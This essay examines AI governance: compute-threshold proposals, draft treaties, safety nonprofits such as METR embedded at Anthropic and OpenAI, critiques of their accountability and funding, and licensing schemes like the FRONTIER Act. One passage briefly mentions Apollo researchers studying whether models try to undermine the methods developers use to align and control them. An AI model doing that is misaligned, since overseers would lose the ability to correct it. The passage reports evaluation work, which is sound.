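Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues wrote an early example, *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, after a 2023 government-commissioned review of Britain's computing needs said little about dangerous uses of compute. They called this omission a missed opportunity. Most of them worked at policy institutes or universities, and one worked at OpenAI. They asked ministers to consider making companies report training runs above a very high threshold, and possibly making them apply for a licence later. Compute providers would have to check the identity of their largest AI customers, as banks do with theirs. Researchers who wanted a large share of a planned public computing facility would have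 to show that they would use it responsibly or submit to outside review. This last rule would work much as the NIH guidelines did, by binding whoever accepts the public resource, so a frontier developer with its own data centres could ignore it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a much better-known letter in March 2023. Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Most of the signatories weren't training such a system themselves, so they were asking other people to hold back. They added that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. No leading developer paused its training.

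The pause letter included a larger role for private experts. During the six-month pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit and oversee. But the signatories also objected to leaving decisions about civilisation to "unelected tech leaders", and critics can make the same objection to unelected safety experts. The letter doesn't explain who would appoint the overseers or what they could do to a laboratory that ignored them.

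Others have written treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of compute, and negotiations for an international agency to enforce it. Miotti, who worked at the AI company Conjecture at the time, offered the text as a template for world leaders.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superintelligent AI for over two decades, proposes three numerical limits in its draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The hardware equivalents given below for the two higher limits are scaled up from the institute's figure for the lowest.

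| Amount of compute | What the draft treaty would do | Roughly equivalent to one week on |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Start monitoring training runs | 16 H100 chips |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban further training of existing models above this amount | 160 H100 chips |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban new training runs above this amount | 1,600 H100 chips |

These limits are strict. The ban on new runs would start at a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the old American executive order, and at a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The draft limits further training because anyone can already download many older models, and the institute thinks governments can't stop people from using them but could stop people from changing them substantially. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let developers do more with the compute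 they were still allowed.

The institute claims no power to enforce any of this. States would have to adopt the treaty, which the institute compares to the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. But its draft would let a technical body created under the treaty help adjust the thresholds over time. A voter who objected to a new threshold would then face a long chain of delegation, even though governments had approved the original arrangement.

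The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" makes a more modest request, but its list of signatories is more striking. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 on the first day, all employees of companies building frontier models, including Amodei. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number at 1,224 a day later and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. The employees were concerned that AI may soon automate AI research and speed up progress by an amount nobody can predict.

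The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The request doesn't include a cap or a pause, so a company could endorse it without changing its plans. The signatories have the knowledge that the third premise requires, but not the independence that the fourth requires. They are also better placed than any nonprofit to repeat what Berg did, because they build the models and could refuse to, but they chose to petition a government instead.

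All five documents ask governments to act, although the pause letter does so only if the laboratories fail to act themselves. None of the signatories or drafters claims a right to impose the rule. METR has generally worked through governments too. Between June 2023 and March 2025, it responded to five requests for comment or draft documents from US government bodies, including a Commerce Department proposal to make companies report large training runs and computing clusters.

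These texts are petitions, so the complaint that safety researchers are trying to rule mostly doesn't apply to them. A petition's content can still be sweeping. If governments adopted the institute's treaty as written, a few researchers in Berkeley would have had great influence over which AI models the world could build, and the governments would be answerable for the treaty.

### How METR's ideas became company policy

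METR has had more direct influence through the companies. In September 2023, then called ARC Evals and part of another nonprofit, it published the basic components of a Responsible Scaling Policy, including tests for dangerous capabilities and a promise to stop if a model became too capable for its safeguards.

Anthropic released its own policy the same month and describes it as the first of its kind. The company consulted ARC Evals while writing it and credited the group with originating the framework. In the first version, Anthropic promised to test a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more processing. A frontier developer had thus voluntarily turned a nonprofit's idea into a compute rule.

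Other companies followed. By February 2025, METR had listed published safety policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic counted more than 16 companies that had committed to safety plans ahead of that month's AI summit in Paris. METR then compared the policies and published their common elements, which gave any company writing a new policy an obvious place to start.

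METR supplied the structure for these policies, and each company decided what to put in it. A company could set a high capability threshold, or promise safeguards it already planned to build. The policies are voluntary, so they don't bind a developer that never adopts one. In its statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic said that governments needed to enforce transparency about such plans and help measure the risks.

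### What embedded evaluators can see, publish and stop

Amodei proposed a closer relationship between companies and outside experts in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026. He wanted AI capabilities to advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His plan had three steps: evaluators embedded inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to that step. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

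METR has the widest access at Anthropic. Six of its employees have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which cites the company's announcement. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

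METR may publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company can't veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories it has defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction hides. Readers would at least learn that something was missing and that METR objected.

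These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* carries a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. That fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

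Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is building three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will be able to publish without approval but will see less than METR does.

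OpenAI's arrangements vary more. METR can choose its own research priorities, but only within the company's largest reinforcement-learning run and the agreed access. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) let METR query versions of the model saved at different points in training and read records of its behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of what it learns.

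Six people from Apollo Research are spending four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to align and control them. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it looks bad for the company, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

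This restriction matters because people often reveal a problem in conversation before anyone writes it down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a related complaint to Boise State Public Radio that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised. On the published terms, he is right. METR had asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff, but an assessor who must tell OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee can't interview that employee privately.

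Outsiders have already used their right to publish, with some effect. In May 2026, before it had employee-like access, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and level of detail. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked one way in which research might accelerate substantially. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, since METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November.

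Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access, but not for the power to stop a training run or a release. A bank examiner who finds something alarming reports to an agency that can order the bank to change course, whereas METR can only tell the company and write a report that someone with more power may read. METR's president, Chris Painter, took his concerns about AI agents to the US Senate in September 2026. If Congress created the agency that Amodei wants, evaluators like METR could report to someone with the power to block a model.

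## Objections to safety nonprofits as rule-makers, and the replies

Safety nonprofits have critics who otherwise agree on little. Conservative campaigners see them as new censors. Research groups on the left say they distract from the people AI already harms. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, fear rules that would stop them from publishing their models. Much of this criticism is advocacy, and some of its factual claims don't match the public record. Several of the objections are still sound, and they become stronger as a nonprofit moves from giving advice to writing rules that others must follow.

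### Nobody elected them

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) warns that "unelected intermediaries" may gain influence over what AI systems tell people and who can use them. The foundation is an advocacy group that campaigns against online censorship. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who founded the AI & Democracy Foundation and advised OpenAI on a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. The advocacy group says he once lobbied for Facebook to censor Donald Trump, but according to its own summary of his 2021 submission to Facebook's Oversight Board, he set out options between restoring Trump's account and banning it, such as delaying posts for a week. The OpenAI programme is also an odd example of experts shutting the public out, because it offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI.

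Law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein make a more careful case in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024). They say nonprofits may have "a severe accountability problem" because the sitting board typically chooses its own successors. A company's shareholders can vote its directors out or sue them, but a nonprofit has no shareholders. Its donors can stop giving, and a state attorney general can take it to court, as California's has done with the OpenAI Foundation. A developer who thinks a nonprofit has set a foolish threshold can do neither.

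METR's president, Chris Painter, has answered that METR is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. This may accurately describe METR's motives, but it isn't accountability in Bovens's sense, because the public has no forum in which to question METR's directors and no way to replace them.

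A self-perpetuating board can still do its job well. In Denmark and some other parts of Europe, charitable foundations own ordinary businesses, and the foundations' boards answer to neither shareholders nor donors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these businesses generally perform about as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on social performance, but it suggests that they do as well or better, perhaps because their managers can think about the long term. This is reasonable evidence that insulation from outside pressure doesn't ruin an organisation. It is much weaker evidence for letting an insulated organisation make rules, because a developer under a binding rule can't switch to another rule-maker as a customer can switch to another business.

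The objection that nobody elects safety nonprofits has little force when they only give advice, since nobody elects newspapers or professors either. It is serious when they make binding rules, but it applies as much to companies and universities. Most officials at a public agency are also unelected, but an elected legislature creates the agency, sets its budget and can abolish it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators could place one or a few government-appointed directors on the boards of AI companies, or have employees or safety organisations choose some directors. A nonprofit that wanted binding powers could add such directors to its own board, though it would give up some of the insulation that may have helped the Danish foundations.

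### A few donors pay for most of the work

Outsiders can partly check how far a safety nonprofit depends on a few rich people. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more to Epoch, the research group whose estimates of training compute many policy papers use. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) breaks down a fundraising drive by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty with a 10²⁴ FLOP limit. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* gives the totals from METR's 2024 tax filing.

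| Organisation | Money | Largest source |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About $50.1 million in listed donations, June 2022 to October 2026 | Coefficient Giving, about 96% |
| MIRI | About $3.4 million from its 2025 fundraiser, including matching funds | Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 47% |
| METR | $13.6 million in revenue in 2024 | Not public |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months, announced August 2026 | Not public |

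Epoch depends almost entirely on one funder, Coefficient Giving. The 96% leaves out small gifts, contract work and one grant of unstated size, but including them probably wouldn't change the share much. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, directs the donations of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has directed more than $4 billion, with the largest share going to global health, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice*. If Coefficient stopped funding Epoch, Epoch would have to shrink drastically or find another major funder.

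Epoch makes no rules, and it says it doesn't lobby or recommend policies. It also says its staff disagree about whether AI progress will be good for the world. But it says it might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would affect, and point out that the threshold would have to rise to keep that number small. Legislators could easily base a law on such estimates, so a group that only provides estimates can still influence the rules.

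MIRI has a broader donor base. About 350 people gave roughly $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on long-term risks, matched $1.6 million of it. Returning donors supplied 62% of the $1.8 million. MIRI had hoped to raise $6 million, so its donors evidently couldn't give it as much as it wanted.

METR is harder to judge. Contributions made up 99.7% of its 2024 revenue, and it reported no income from selling services. It names more than a dozen supporters on its website, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, but does not disclose how much each gave. The $71 million it raised in 2026 is about five times its total 2024 revenue. In an advocacy essay about the money behind AI safety, Glasspool Malone and Malone cite the writer Kevin Bass, who searched public records and could match only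 one grant, $350,000 from the Packard Foundation, to the fundraising period.

American law allows charities to keep donors' names out of the public copy of their tax filings, so METR has done nothing unusual. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects it sorts into six levels of confidentiality, from public to tightly restricted. A research group can reasonably work this way, but in a body with power over developers, the same practice would come close to what Buchanan and Keohane treat as a sign of illegitimacy, because nobody outside could tell whether one donor supplied a tenth of the money or nine-tenths. Epoch already publishes the amounts and dates of its funding, so this kind of disclosure is practicable.

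A common reply is that AI companies spend far more on influencing policy than the nonprofits do. Glasspool Malone and Malone report that Anthropic committed $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. That is almost five times METR's total spending of $8.2 million in 2024. Campaign money is different from lobbying, which large companies report separately. For 2024, Meta reported about $24 million of federal lobbying on all subjects and OpenAI less than $2 million. This reply is weaker than it was, because METR's recent commitments exceed all of these sums, although METR will spend most of the money on research.

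A nonprofit's dependence on a few donors is a reason to read its advice more carefully, and a stronger reason not to let it set binding rules, because a donor could then influence those rules by threatening to withdraw funding. An industry body funded by its members' fees has the same weakness, and its members have a more direct stake in the rules. A public agency usually depends on one legislature for its money, but its budget is public and voters can replace the legislators who approve it.

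### They share one outlook

Critics often trace the nonprofits' agenda to effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes effective altruism as a philanthropic movement that urges people to give where each dollar is calculated to do the most good. The movement began with measurable causes such as malaria nets. Some members then adopted longtermism, the view that decisions made today should give heavy weight to people who may live far in the future.

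Critics worry that counting enough possible future people can make almost any present harm look small, including the harm from delaying a useful medical model. Suppose a compute limit reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The limit saves 8,000 lives on average if one counts only the eight billion people now alive, and about a million if one also counts a trillion people who might live later. Glasspool Malone and Malone compare this reasoning to the doctrine associated with Dick Cheney, George W. Bush's vice-president, that the United States should treat a one per cent chance of a catastrophic attack as a certainty.

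Critics also argue that money can create an apparent consensus. If the same donors support the researchers, evaluators, policy groups and journalists, these people will train, hire and cite one another even without a conspiracy. There is some evidence of this overlap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund appears among the donors of Epoch, METR and MIRI. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported for the conservative Washington Examiner that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. Transformer, which covers AI policy and has itself written about these connections, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

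However, a shared outlook has not produced agreement about what to do. MIRI wants a treaty that bans large training runs, METR works inside the companies that carry them out, and Epoch takes no position. METR also criticised an Anthropic risk report, although many people at Anthropic have links to the same movement. Concern about extinction doesn't require longtermism, because a one per cent chance of killing everyone alive today would mean 80 million deaths on average.

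The Foundation for Freedom Online makes the charge in a more partisan form. It objects to the views on immigration it attributes to METR's chief executive, and to METR's work with RAND, a research organisation that it says gets over half its funding from the US government. METR doesn't mention RAND in the partnerships section of its website, but that is weak evidence about whether they work together. Even if they do, RAND's government contracts would not make METR a government body, and the chief executive's views on immigration have no bearing on whether a company's monitoring system can catch a misbehaving AI agent.

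The criticism is more persuasive when it concerns values. Researchers can estimate how likely a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is to help someone build a weapon, but their research can't settle how much delay in medicine a society should accept to reduce that likelihood. If almost everyone who drafts a threshold gives similar weight to remote disasters, the number they choose will reflect that judgement, even though nobody voted on it. If the threshold is only advice, the drafters can address this by stating the judgement openly and inviting rivals to publish other numbers. A binding threshold needs a decision by people who can represent more than one outlook. University departments and regulatory agencies can become just as uniform, though a change of government sometimes brings different views into an agency.

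### Staff and money pass between nonprofits, companies and government

In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, was calling on AI companies to use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asked whether the forum's members qualify. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown University centre that had received effective altruist funding, and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser to Transluce. Both groups are now among OpenAI's outside assessors.

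Bak-Coleman, a researcher, mapped these connections with heavy use of AI. He says the map is incomplete and asks readers to report mistakes. His argument doesn't depend on every connection on the map being correct, or on anyone acting in bad faith. He borrows a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the conflicts would trust the assessment materially less. He then applies it to the oil industry. If people with money in BP and Shell funded a charity that funded the companies' inspectors, he argues, few outsiders would call those inspectors independent.

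In September 2026, Kevin Bass alleged more specifically that money from Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic goes through the Good Ventures foundation and Coefficient Giving to help fund METR, which then assesses Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim, with a note that Protos hadn't checked it. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denied that the shares had gone to Coefficient itself. METR doesn't name Coefficient or Good Ventures among its supporters, but its list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which can combine money from many donors.

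The chain that Bass describes fits Epoch better than METR, because Epoch receives nearly all its listed donations from Coefficient. For METR, the chain looks more plausible through other donors. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Jaan Tallinn had led its first funding round and that Eric Schmidt had taken part. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR thanks both organisations for support. The 2021 investments don't show what either man holds today, but Bak-Coleman's question can be fair even if neither man influenced METR's findings.

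Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. It has also done contract work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch discloses all this, which may be enough for a research group. But a body that set binding compute limits could hardly own shares in chip companies, since tightening the limits might reduce the value of its investments.

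METR has become stricter about whose donations it accepts. Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She said it would accept donations from employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now says it can't accept donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. METR takes no money from the companies themselves, but it uses a large amount of free access to their models for research and evaluations. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw that access.

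METR's new one-line rule will soon face a hard test. When Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stakes was worth $112 billion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is more than twenty times the total Coefficient Giving had directed by late 2025. Many of the company's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. The rule covers employees but doesn't mention former employees or foundations they may endow. If other nonprofits accept this money, they could end up assessing a company whose share price determines how much their donors can give.

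METR also has connections with governments. It belongs to a consortium run by a US standards agency and to California's cybersecurity task force. The UK's AI Security Institute is a partner and donor, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. These connections give METR access to officials who can write its ideas into rules. They also give elected governments a little influence over METR, which critics of unelected experts might welcome.

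The usual defence of staff moving between AI companies and safety nonprofits is that almost nobody else understands frontier models. This is a good defence when others can check the finding. If a former OpenAI employee discovers a hole in a monitoring system, for example, the company's engineers can check whether it exists. But the defence is poor for judgements that can't be checked, such as whether a risk is low enough to accept. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises one METR review as questioning the method of an Anthropic risk report while affirming that the risk was low, a conclusion readers have to take largely on trust.

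Staff moves between AI developers and safety nonprofits weaken some of the nonprofits' advice, but not all of it. To make binding decisions, the nonprofits would need rules on shareholdings and a waiting period between working for a developer and judging it, as many governments require of their own officials. An AI company judging itself has a far worse conflict of interest than any of the nonprofits. Universities that take company grants or computing credits have a conflict similar to the nonprofits'.

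### Their rules favour large companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was alleging that Anthropic talks about danger to get rules that hurt its rivals. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe their warnings. Sacks was talking about a company, and a nonprofit with no model to sell doesn't gain when a start-up fails. But a rule proposed by either can protect large companies, even if its author is sincere and never intended it to.

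Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, extended the charge to nonprofits in October 2023. He told Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, that warnings like Tegmark's gave ammunition to companies lobbying to ban open AI research. Meta was then releasing its leading models for anyone to download, so it had a commercial interest in the argument too. Glasspool Malone and Malone describe how the damage could happen. Licences, mandatory tests, compute reports and lawyers cost a company about the same whatever its size, so Anthropic can pay for them, while a start-up or a university may give up.

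Whether a computing threshold burdens small developers depends heavily on where it is set. A requirement that applies above 10²⁶ FLOP affects only the few companies that can afford such a training run. The low limits in MIRI's draft treaty would affect small developers. Its ban on further training would catch a group that spent about a week adapting a downloaded model on 160 advanced chips, which is within reach of many start-ups and some universities. A fixed threshold can also catch more developers over time as typical training runs get larger. Raising it would spare them, but because algorithms are also improving, some models below the new threshold would be more capable than those the rule originally covered.

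Whatever the threshold, open-model developers face another difficulty because they can't retrieve copies of a model they have published. The agency that Amodei proposes could order a dangerous model withdrawn. A company that sells access through its own servers could comply by switching the model off, but an open developer could not. Safety researchers see this as a reason for strict testing before publication, while open developers see a rule that only closed companies can fully obey. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about how much danger would justify giving up the benefits of open models, such as outside scrutiny and lower prices.

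The companies' own proposals give some idea of what rules look like when the regulated party writes them. According to Mowshowitz, a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic would have overridden much state AI law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer known for his work at the nonprofit Encode, criticised the company over it. He granted that the bill had good provisions, but thought it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal executive to block a model. Amodei replied at length, citing decisions Anthropic had made for safety to its own disadvantage, including support for California's SB 53 and for export controls on chips. The exchange is evidence against the idea that Anthropic and the nonprofits are pursuing one strategy, though it doesn't show whose bill would have been better.

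Capture is a more obvious danger when a company drafts the rule than when a nonprofit does. It is best known in public agencies, and universities face it where companies pay for their research. When a nonprofit gives advice, the objection is best treated as a demand for information about how many developers the proposed number would affect and how much each would have to spend. Anyone who adopts the number as law needs that information first, as well as a way for small developers to challenge the rule.

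### Catastrophe crowds out present harms

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies AI's effects on workers and communities. In 2023 its founder, Timnit Gebru, and three co-authors responded to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and left out the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. The AI Now Institute, another research group, argues that the logic of a few dominant technology firms has shaped the whole field, including its belief that bigger models are better.

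Both groups distrust rule-making by experts of any kind. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, a critical essay, describes their aim as moving authority from companies and regulators towards the communities that AI affects. Its example is DAIR's Data Workers' Inquiry, which paid data workers in Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany to document their own conditions. A Kenyan content moderator knows things about the job's psychological toll that an American ethics researcher can't. By the same reasoning, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley will overlook harms that none of its staff has experienced.

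Recent evidence comes from a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026, where heads of AI companies spoke about existential risk. A former chief of staff of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complained in IPS Journal that, apart from the countries' representatives, the only speaker from outside the industry was Yoshua Bengio, an AI safety scientist. Nobody spoke for civil society, and the briefing left out job losses, algorithmic discrimination, young people's mental health and online violence against women. The former chief of staff acknowledges that these subjects were left out partly because the council's mandate is peace and security.

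One meeting isn't enough to show that concern about catastrophe has reduced attention to other harms in general. It is even weaker evidence about nonprofits, since company executives took up most of the time. Donors don't seem to have abandoned work on present harms either. According to Longterm Wiki's *Humanity AI*, a machine-generated check of a press release, a coalition of foundations has committed $500 million over five years to a programme of that name, meant to give ordinary people more influence over AI. The two agendas also overlap. The former OECD official supports a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for independent evaluations and an agency to oversee frontier AI, and wants those evaluations to cover AI's effects on people as well.

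Cosmos Institute offers a different reply, which questions the alternative of letting communities decide. It asks which community should decide, who defines it, and what happens when communities disagree. It says public consultations usually attract activists, academics and professional participants rather than a random sample of the people affected. It would prefer bodies with direct experience to govern particular uses, with oncologists, for example, setting norms for AI in cancer care. But it accepts that states need to coordinate on thresholds for the most dangerous capabilities. Its questions about representation are fair, but they apply equally to a nonprofit that claims to speak for humanity.

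Compute rules miss some harms whether a nonprofit, a company or an agency writes them. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants may need a tiny fraction of the computing power of a frontier model, so no sensible compute threshold would catch it. A government that treated such thresholds as its whole AI policy would neglect these applicants. A nonprofit that gives advice can specialise in catastrophe, just as a cancer charity can ignore heart disease, but a legislature that turns the advice into law also has to decide what to do for the job applicants, who have as much right to be heard as the people who worry about extinction.

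## The case for private standards bodies and licensed verifiers

A legislature that turned a safety nonprofit's advice into law would still need somebody to check whether companies comply, and few civil servants have the skills. Private organisations could do this work, and Americans have proposed two ways to arrange it. In one, the government would license private assessors, which would compete for the AI companies' business. In the other, the companies would run a joint standards body. Supporters of both expect private bodies to learn faster than a government agency, but the licensed assessors would have a much clearer mandate.

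### Ball's argument and regulatory markets

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, made the general case for private rule-making in *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argues that nobody yet knows how to formally evaluate the safety or reliability of AI systems, so the first rules will probably be wrong and will need frequent revision. Governments revise rules slowly, and Ball thinks they generally should, because they can imprison people and seize their property. A private body can't do either, so letting it experiment is less dangerous. Governments can later write into law whatever has worked.

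Ball concedes that this would give the AI field a lot of power, and he wants transparency rules and government oversight to limit the risk. He had compared much of today's AI policy to settlers on a spaceship to Mars arguing about environmental permits. A reader replied that permits would be urgent if an industrialist planned to pour toxic chemicals into the colony's water. This is a good objection to private bodies with no state power behind them. Ball trusts them to experiment because they can't force anyone to comply, but a company about to cause a disaster may need to be forced.

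The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark had already proposed "regulatory markets", which combine private regulators with state power. The government decides what regulation should achieve and licenses several private regulators, which compete to find the best way of achieving it. Every regulated company must choose one of these regulators, but it can compare their cost and efficiency and switch between them.

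Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this idea into a scheme that developers could join or ignore. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that are technically competent and independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes safety and security standards, and a developer chooses which body to join.
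3. The body audits the developer once a year and certifies it if it meets the standards.
4. A certified developer gains protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses the protection if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The body can withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission can withdraw a negligent body's licence.

Developers might all join the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball proposes that every client of a body lose its legal protection if the commission revokes the body's licence. A careful developer would then avoid a lax body, because another client's accident could lead to revocation and expose it to lawsuits. He calls revocation a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct. It may be too blunt to use if one body certifies most of the industry, because most developers would lose their protection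 at once.

Ball would rather regulate companies than individual models, and he doubts that computing power is a good basis for domestic rules. He objects that fixed thresholds tend to catch more small firms over time, and that early thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier. He also opposes using chips to monitor what developers compute, because this would build a security weakness into the hardware and might let the government watch all AI computing.

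### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The most detailed federal version of the licensing design is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan lists three sponsors from each party. The bill uses computing power to determine which developers it covers, then adds duties based on their revenue and spending.

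| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties, on top of those of the tier above |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
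| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier |

The sums cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that regulation shouldn't treat every developer the same. The tiers partly address the complaint that safety rules overburden small companies. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish reports on it but wouldn't have to pay a verifier.

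The annual auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the licensed verifier (in the bill, an "independent verification organization") judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit and fail the verifier's assessment.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering their tests, how they would keep them up to date, and how they would get developers to fix deficiencies. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate. Panels of experts could advise on the decision.

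The developer hires the verifier and presumably pays it. For the annual audit, the bill bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. The section on verifiers has no such rule about fees, although the Under Secretary would have to write regulations on conflicts of interest and make verifiers report their funding.

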